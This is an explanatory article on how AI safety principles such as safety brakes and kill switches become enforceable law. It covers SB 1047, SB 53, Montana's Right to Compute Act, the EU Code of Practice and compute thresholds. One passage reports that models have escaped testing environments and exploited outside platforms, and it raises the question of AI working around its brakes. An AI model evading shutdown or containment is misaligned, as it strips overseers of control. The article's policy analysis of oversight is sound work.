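# How broad AI safety principles become enforceable rules, and the rules' unintended effects

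## What a safety principle needs before it can be enforced

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, a safety brake is any required means of slowing or stopping an AI system. Neither "safety brake" nor "kill switch" has a fixed legal meaning. Both express the principle that people should be able to halt a machine that is doing harm. A law must also state who must do what, by when, and how a regulator or court would determine whether they had complied. Drafters of technology laws have often had trouble specifying these details.

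In *Governing AI* (May 2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments require safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. He compared them with the brakes that engineers have long built into elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. His main example is the elevator. People in the 1850s distrusted elevators until Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own above a crowd at the 1854 World's Fair in New York, and a new brake caught the car. City building codes later required such brakes.

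The elevator is an unusually easy case for a lawmaker, though. The brake only has to stop the car, and the broken cable triggers it without anyone making a decision. Once stopped, the car is reasonably safe. Anyone can test the brake by cutting a cable. Cities also wrote their codes after Otis had a working device that they could require. Smith's other examples are less simple. A school bus needs a driver trained to use the emergency brake, and Smith praises aircraft warning systems for leaving the decision to the pilot.

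The proposal had four steps. Government would define which systems are high-risk, developers would build in the brakes, operators would test and monitor the systems, and the systems would run only in licensed data centres with a second brake of their own. This is more than a slogan, but it leaves six questions open.

- Whom does the duty bind? The blueprint's summary has operators build the brakes, while its detailed section gives the job to developers. Smith's Senate testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), divided the work four months later: developers build the brake, and the companies that put the system to use prove that they can operate it. Montana's Right to Compute Act places its duty on the latter group.
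- What must stop? Smith would start with systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act at least semi-autonomously and could cause large-scale harm. A brake might disconnect one such system from a water plant, or it might shut off the underlying model for every customer who uses it.
- Who decides? Smith wrote of "the right people". They could be the plant's staff, the developer or a public official. Under the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
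- How fast? "Quickly", in the blueprint. A court could not easily say whether an hour was quick.
- How does anyone prove it? Operators would have to show that humans can stay in control at all times, but Smith named no test that would settle the point.
- What happens on failure? The data centre's brake covers the failure of the first one. The proposal attaches no penalty to a company that neglects its duty, and it does not describe the fail-safe state, meaning the condition in which a stopped system should come to rest. An elevator can simply hang there. A power grid that has just lost its controller still has to match supply to demand.

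Smith told the senators that the details "deserve further consideration". In the blueprint, he answered the objection that a capable AI might work around its brakes by saying that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, unable to evade human oversight. That answer is now outdated. In November 2026, the California Governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Many regulators would no longer be satisfied with a brake that works only if the AI system cooperates.

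People can also agree on a term while disagreeing about what the law should require. In his testimony, Smith welcomed a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley because it recognised the role of safety brakes. But in the senators' one-page outline, the phrase covers telling consumers when an AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review, neither of which would stop an out-of-control AI running a power grid.

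The California recommendations contain two separate measures. The first is a shutdown duty, which would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models, even if no one ever orders them to use those protocols. The second is a power to issue shutdown orders, which would let the state require an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power needs a trigger, the event or finding required before an official may use it. LAist uses the single term "kill switch" for both measures in the headline of *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

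### What there is to switch off

Whether a shutdown clause can work depends on how companies make and distribute AI models. A developer trains a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The number of operations is called training compute. Laws write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, and commonly use it to define frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

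Training happens in a few very large facilities. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. Running the finished model to answer requests, known as inference, can be done on less specialised equipment, and Smith says it takes place in data centres in several countries. An order to stop training can therefore apply to a single building, while an order to stop inference has to cover every place where a copy of the model runs.

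A safety principle also has to apply to the right company. A deployer is a business or public body that uses a model in a product, service or facility. It often doesn't hold the model's weights, and instead sends requests over the internet to a model on someone else's computers. The deployer can disconnect its own product, while the developer or the cloud company can cut off everyone at once, including deployers that have done nothing wrong.

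A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off every copy, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users can also train or alter it further, producing a derivative model that may behave quite differently from the original. A law that makes developers responsible for shutdown must therefore specify whether the duty covers copies and derivatives. Some developers could not comply if it did, but excluding them could leave a dangerous model outside the law because its weights are public.

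### From principle to enforcement

A safety principle usually passes through a series of documents before anyone can be penalized for violating it: a statute, an agency's rule, a technical standard and a company's own plan, though not every law uses all four. Different people write these documents, and each one can lose part of what the previous one meant. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI governance has concentrated on the substance of rules and neglected the legal infrastructure that generates and implements them.

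A safety principle first loses something when lawmakers replace its purpose with a proxy they can measure. The purpose of a speed limit is safe driving, and the proxy is 55 miles per hour, which is much easier to follow and enforce. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "governance misspecification" to describe a rule whose proxy no longer serves its purpose, or never did. Turning a principle into a concrete rule also exposes conflicts. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a principle can call for both privacy and freedom from bias, but a concrete rule has to address the conflict between them, because testing for bias may require the personal information that privacy rules protect.

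A statute leaves choices to the officials who carry it out. California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, was signed in September 2025. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), still treated some basic matters as design choices for the state, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety documents must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Rulemaking can also cause delays. US federal agencies must normally allow a public comment period and then wait another 30 days before a rule takes effect, though there are exceptions. A model may change before this process ends.

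Technical standards are supposed to turn a legal term into something engineers can check, but that requires engineers to agree on how. Guha and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-made. Several proposals would require them, but experts dispute whether they work reliably, particularly in text. Safety brakes for AI raise the same difficulty. Otis had already developed the elevator brake when cities wrote their codes, but a legislature that requires an AI system to detect and disengage from "unintended behavior", as Smith suggested, may be asking for something that nobody yet knows how to certify.

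The principle next needs a company document that sets out how it will be applied. Microsoft produced one voluntarily. It adopted six ethical principles in 2018, turned them into a corporate standard for its engineers, and by May 2023 had carried out roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses. SB 53 makes part of that process compulsory. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches specified high-risk situations. This leaves the detail to the people who know the models best. It also lets them decide how much to promise, and an investigator will struggle to show that a company has broken a vague commitment.

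Finally, enforcement needs a penalty and someone able to detect violations. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek a civil penalty and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no US agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI systems, and that private auditors raise problems of independence. California has since passed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

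### Four kinds of unintended effect

An unintended effect is a documented or measured result that a rule's drafters did not seek. There are four kinds, which need different fixes.

Some rules fail to do what they were written to do. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress tried to settle a fight over home taping by adding royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become the standard, and the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device. The judges recognised that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but adopted it because the text was plain.

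Some definitions are too broad. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. After San Francisco banned facial recognition by city agencies in 2019, staff discovered that city-issued iPhones were illegal, even with face unlocking turned off, because they had the feature, according to a Wired report quoted in Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019).

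A single rule can cover both too much and too little. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by operations per second. The government raised the threshold from 195 million in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000 because ordinary machines kept overtaking it. By then buyers could link unrestricted computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006. Training compute is a different quantity, but a legal threshold based on it faces the same risk of becoming outdated.

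A third kind of rule changes behaviour in ways its drafters did not want. After the US began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department extended the controls to those chips a year later. This is good evidence that a company will design products to fall just within a rule's limits, but it does not establish that China ended up with more computing power than it would have had without any rule.

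The fourth kind creates a new hazard. For example, an emergency stop that cuts off an AI system while it is running a city's traffic signals could cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. This kind matters most for shutdown laws, but technology law provides the least evidence about it, because none of the historical cases in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* is a clear example. Better evidence has to come from industries that already use automatic stops.

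Much of what critics say about AI laws is prediction. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) warns that developers may meet the EU AI Act's requirements without making their systems safe. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) works through a scenario in which compliance is high and audits find no problems while the risk moves elsewhere. GeekWire, reporting on Microsoft's 2023 launch, suggested that the licensing Smith also wanted could shield established firms, since few rivals could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft had working on AI governance. All three predictions are plausible, and the third involves a mechanism that someone could measure, but none is yet a finding about a law in operation.

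*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts the elevator among the inventions that provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. It argues that such laws tend to entrench incumbents and replace old legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules", and it favors the common law, the general body of judge-made rules, instead. Smith drew nearly the opposite lesson from the elevator. The example cannot settle the matter for AI, because legally requiring a proven brake is different from requiring one that has not yet been invented.

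Rulemakers sometimes knowingly accept a rule's unwelcome effects. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines regulatory failure as missing the stated objectives or doing net social harm, and a rule can have drawbacks without doing either. Whoever sets a speed limit knows that it will slow some drivers who would have been safe going faster, and accepts this to have a rule the police can enforce. San Francisco's ban had both an unintended effect and an accepted one. The supervisors had not meant to outlaw their employees' phones, and in December 2019 they voted unanimously to protect the city from lawsuits over devices whose facial recognition nobody can remove, as Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Fine Tunes Facial Recognition Policy* (2019) reported. They still prohibited employees from using the feature, so they chose to accept the inconvenience of typing a passcode.

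## Choosing between a fixed rule, a standard of care and a required plan

A legislature that has agreed on a safety principle still has to decide what kind of duty to impose. AI bills mainly use five kinds, and often combine them.

- A prescriptive rule states what a company must do or use. The EU AI Act has one for the data behind certain AI tools, which must meet a standard for their "statistical properties", as Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out.
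- A performance requirement fixes a result and leaves the means to the company. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an AI-assisted car brake could face the same test as any other brake.
- A standard of care is an open-ended duty, such as "reasonable care", whose content a court settles case by case. California's SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, ended up with one.
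- A management-based duty requires a company to write, follow and review a risk plan, but lets it choose the measures. California's SB 53 does this.
- A disclosure duty requires a company to publish facts about itself. In July 2025 a legislative committee proposed that SB 53 make developers state whether they could shut down their own models. Its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), noted that this would not oblige any developer to have that ability.

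A shutdown duty could require a specific type of switch, a plant's return to human control within ten minutes, reasonable care in preparing for a shutdown, or a written plan or public statement. Of these, only the ten-minute limit directly tests whether the system stops.

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared fixed rules and open standards by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. A standard costs more to use, because everyone it covers has to estimate what it requires and a court has to decide afterwards. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

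Suppose a fixed rule costs R more to write than a standard of care but saves s each time someone applies it. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper if n × s is greater than R. A speed limit easily meets this condition because millions of drivers apply it every day. The answer is less clear for frontier AI models. Few companies train them, so n is small, but a dispute over a single model could be very expensive, so s may be large. Drafting may also be a recurring cost, because officials will have to rewrite any rule that the technology makes obsolete.

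Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be as short as a single number, and a standard can come with a page of factors for a court to weigh. Adding factors makes a standard more informative, but a company still learns only after it has acted whether it did enough.

### When a required plan makes sense

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examined a third option, the required plan, which regulators had already adopted for food, chemicals and pollution. US government inspectors in meat plants traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture also required each company to analyse its own process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor those limits and correct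 any breach. The company chooses the limits and methods, and doesn't need approval for its plan. Inspectors can read the plan and records, take samples, and find the company in violation if it ships contaminated meat.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of regulation depends on how easily the government can measure the result it cares about, and on how much the regulated companies differ from each other and change over time.

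| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Result cheap to measure | Prescriptive rule or performance requirement | Performance requirement |
| Result expensive to measure | Prescriptive rule | Required plan |

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI as a whole is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, which they call "guardrails", and that regulators should use management-based "leashes" instead. One fixed rule they discuss is a ban on developers using racial variables. A model could still learn to discriminate through zip codes, and the ban might prevent the developer from discovering the problem.

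They make an exception for AI that has a narrow, well-defined task or is part of a larger technical system, where an ordinary performance test may be possible. This exception matters for safety brakes because an inspector could time how long a waterworks takes to return to manual control, while nobody can easily measure how far a general-purpose model has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The case for relying on plans is therefore weaker for infrastructure operators than for frontier model developers.

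Some required plans also demand very little. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. But companies do not have to follow their plans, and the public cannot read them. The 1992 federal chemical-safety rule, which followed the accident that killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, is much stricter. Companies must take steps to ensure that staff follow the procedures, certify them every year and arrange compliance audits every three years. Coglianese and Lazer warn that unless regulators can ensure that companies take public goals seriously and carry out their plans, companies will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

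### Principles first, under close supervision

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start by requiring frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do this. The requirements should become more specific as good practices emerge.

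The right level of detail can vary between requirements. Schuett and colleagues think that lawmakers can already list the kinds of information developers should report. They would state the duties to prevent and monitor misuse in abstract terms, because the best techniques will keep changing. Those duties could include being ready to withdraw a model quickly, so on this view a developer's shutdown duty should also start out fairly general.

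The proposed supervision is demanding. Before each release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. A legislature that enacted the principles without the supervision would not be following this advice.

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

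- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

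Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the point about incentives could favour rules, if companies cannot be trusted to choose their own safety measures, or principles, if companies would treat rules as boxes to tick. The claim that regulators can judge what they could not have specified seems the most important of the seven, but it is open to doubt. Judging a safety case also takes expertise, and in the same year Guha and colleagues found no US agency well placed to audit AI systems.

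Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if adequate safety measures already exist and lawmakers can describe them, if people outside the leading companies can innovate on safety about as well as those inside, and if legal certainty is a key aim. They did not think these conditions generally held for frontier AI in 2024. US nuclear regulation, by contrast, largely started with concrete rules written by in-house experts, which regulators later modified in light of a more principle-based approach.

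The first of these conditions may already hold for some infrastructure. An operator that ran its plant by hand before installing an AI system presumably still knows how, and a legislature could require it to keep that ability.

### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

Montana almost did this with Senator Daniel Zolnikov's SB 212, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The act mainly limits government. Any state or local restriction on lawful private computing that infringes rights to property and free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test, known as strict scrutiny, is very hard for a government to pass. But the bill as introduced also placed three duties on anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure.

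1. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
2. In a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider, "as appropriate", the disruption that might follow.
3. The deployer had to implement a risk management policy, test it and review it every year. The policy had to include a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI.

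This was a performance requirement that included a standard of care, followed by a management-based duty. The word "reasonable" left a court to decide the time limit, much as Brad Smith's "quickly" would have. The second duty only required the deployer to consider the danger of stopping a system that people depend on. The third was the most concrete, because an operator either has or has not tested whether it can run the plant without the AI.

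Montana legislators then replaced all three with a single duty in the amended *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025). They also replaced the requirement for "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with one for "a risk management policy". Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

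| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls a critical facility, in whole or in part | Only a "critical" AI system, with a list of exclusions |
| Disabling the AI | Deployer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Return to human control | Within a reasonable amount of time | No requirement |
| Disruption from a shutdown | Deployer must consider it | No requirement |
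| Risk policy | Implement, test and review annually, with a fallback | Develop one that is reasonable and considers a recognised framework |
| When to write the policy | Not stated | After deployment, with no deadline |
| Existing federal plan | No provision | Counts as compliance |

As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an operator of a covered system to write a reasonable risk policy at some point after it starts using the system. The operator must consider a recognised framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but may leave out a means of disabling the AI, a fallback, a test and an annual review. The Act does not require the operator to follow the policy or show it to anyone, and it provides no penalty. Massachusetts requires more of its chemical users, who must have their plans certified and send reports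 to the state.

A reasonable policy may still include a way to stop the AI. NIST's framework recommends mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, and after an accident a court might find a policy without such a mechanism unreasonable. But the operator only has to consider the framework, and can choose a different one. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists "ISO/IEC 4200" as one option, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The error probably does little harm, because operators can use any recognised framework.

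The new word "critical" may matter more. The Act covers 22 categories of facility, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, but the duty now applies only if the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState notes that the Act does not define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about individuals, in matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, an AI that opens and closes the valves at a water plant might not be covered. The Act also excludes systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" and many chatbots that have an acceptable use policy.

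The amendment also removed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure from the bill's list of compelling interests that could justify restricting computing. The enacted list mentions only a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a county or state agency could still argue that requiring an off switch serves a compelling interest, but it would have to do so under strict scrutiny and without the statute's support.

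### How sure SB 1047 required developers to be

The 2024 argument over California's SB 1047 was largely about how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe. This requirement went through three main wordings.

The March 2024 version appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes other people might later make to the model.

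That test is very demanding, but a developer could fail it and still train the model. A developer that failed had to adopt safeguards, including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol, and could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. Later amendments to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made it clearer that the test decided who could skip the safeguards, by renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption".

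In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would now need a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Developers could no longer avoid the safeguards by showing that their models were harmless, although the new phrase sounded milder than the old one.

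Opponents said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their models could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replies that the bill at that time expressly said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings is right about the June wording, but the objection would have been stronger against the March version, in which a developer did have to rule out a possibility, though only to qualify for the exemption.

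In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The amended bill listed factors for a court to consider, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how well the developer had investigated the risks.

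Brookings judges that the net result was probably less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care. However, those precedents do not establish how many tests a frontier model needs. California law already made people responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care, so the new wording came closer to clarifying an existing duty than creating a new one.

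Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted a second misreading, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required developers to certify some of their statements under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury requires a person to willfully state as true something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway, leaving the ordinary civil penalties for lying in documents submitted to the government. Other disputed claims, about startups and open-weight models, concerned who the bill covered and what a shutdown meant.

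The misreadings were at most part of the reason for the amendments. Brookings says only that the misreading about certainty "likely played a role". Wiener told KQED that the August changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor while California faced a large budget deficit. The AI developer Anthropic had also asked for changes, some of which were in the bill that passed, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

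Anthropic's request to limit when the state attorney general could sue probably mattered more than the change from "assurance" to "care". Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have sued a developer over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened. The final version allowed a suit only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, which Brookings thought significantly weakened the bill's protection. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so no court had to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

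### SB 53 and the duty to follow a published plan

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, does not support or oppose any particular bill. It finds that AI companies are systematically opaque in key areas and recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies should publish information about their safety practices and the public can check it through outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports.

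Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put this advice into law. The July 2025 draft required large developers to write, implement and publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do to reduce them, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they would respond to a critical incident. The draft set no standard for how good these measures had to be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only had to explain "whether and how" they deal with such risks.

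SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, has the same basic design. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it applies when a model reaches those thresholds, and the risks of using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore imposes both a disclosure duty and a management-based duty. In Kaplow's terms, the state has passed the cost of writing the rules to the companies.

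A company can also change its rules, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken an inconvenient promise, as long as it does so publicly. Publication still gives journalists, customers and rival companies a chance to object, which Massachusetts' secret chemical plans do not.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and remained the core of California's frontier AI law late that year. The ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover do not include the ability to shut down a model, though a developer could promise this in its section on responding to incidents. The governor's office proposed a separate shutdown duty in November 2026, which suggests that it did not expect companies to make that promise in their own frameworks.

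### How the EU turned one article into detailed commitments

The EU began with binding duties stated in general terms. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. As Schuett and colleagues summarise it, providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify which risks to assess, how much risk is too much, or how many days a provider has to report an incident.

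The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, answers some of these questions. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, civil society and governments. Its safety and security chapter expands the article into ten commitments, each with more specific measures. The duty to "assess and mitigate" becomes a sequence of steps:

1. Write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office.
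2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
4. Compare the results with acceptance criteria that the company set in advance, allowing a margin of safety.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.
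6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market.

The duty to report incidents "without undue delay" becomes a set of deadlines. A company has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These are fixed rules in Kaplow's sense, and anyone can apply them by counting days.

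The rest of the chapter is mostly a detailed management-based duty. It sets out what companies must consider and in what order, but they still define their own acceptance criteria. A company with lax criteria could complete every step and release a risky model, unless the AI Office rejected the criteria. The fifth step is the closest the code comes to a shutdown duty, and it also depends on those criteria.

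Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must show the AI Office its compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

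## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A law about catastrophic AI risk would ideally cover only the models that could cause a catastrophe. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained, and testing it afterward reveals only part of what it can do. Legislators therefore use proxies for danger that a company can look up or calculate, mainly the amount of training compute, the cost of that compute and the company's revenue.

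Training compute is a popular criterion because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a developer has to plan the size of a run before starting it. Cost identifies the few companies that can afford to develop a frontier model. Revenue has little to do with danger, but a committee added a threshold of $100 million a year to California's SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly analysis of July 2025. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

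The table compares definitions from two California bills, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (Wiener, 2025). It also includes definitions from the EU AI Act, the European Commission's guidelines on it, and Representative Ted Lieu's federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Model threshold | Company threshold | Later fine-tuning | Who may update it |
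|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None | Makes a new covered model if it takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs over $10 million | A state agency could change the compute figures, with a board's approval |
| SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | The developer's own later training counts towards the total | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
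| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10^25 operations | None | Counts towards the total; another company becomes responsible if it adds over a third of the original compute | The European Commission |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Compute that would cost over $100 million | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology | No rule | The Secretary of Homeland Security, every year |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

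The Kill Switch Act may have a gap for new models. It covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular AI system, a model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and its operator would have no shutdown duty for it until 2028. The gap disappears if the phrase means the company's whole AI business. The Secretary could settle this, because the bill calls for updated definitions within 90 days of enactment. The bill also leaves out companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and companies that keep a model entirely to themselves.

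### Fine-tuning and distillation

Developers keep training a model after its initial training run, and other companies may train it further. Under SB 1047, a company that did enough of this additional training would have been responsible for the result as a new covered model. If it did less, the altered copy would have remained a derivative model, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

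SB 53 counts the computing operations in the original training run together with those in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material changes that the developer makes later. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting one large run into several small ones. But a company that adapts someone else's model is usually not covered, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A startup could use 10^24 operations to make a rival's open-weight model more dangerous without becoming a frontier developer.

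Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^24. The Kill Switch Act refers only to a system "developed utilizing" a certain amount of computing power, which could mean the final training run alone or could include earlier runs and failed experiments.

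Distillation is harder to fit into these definitions. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. SB 53 leaves unclear whether the large model's compute counts. The EU AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the process. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York, California and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. New York tried a more direct approach to distillation. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

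### Converting models and dollars into operations

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

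6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is more than twice the EU threshold and less than a quarter of California's. A developer using the same text would need a model of about 830 billion parameters to reach 10^26. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which the developer has to add separately. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count.

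DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, performed about as well as some of the leading American models of the time, but was trained with about a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU's presumption of systemic risk. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Converting a dollar threshold requires a price and a speed. Suppose that an AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

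$100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours = 1.8 × 10^11 chip-seconds

(1.8 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

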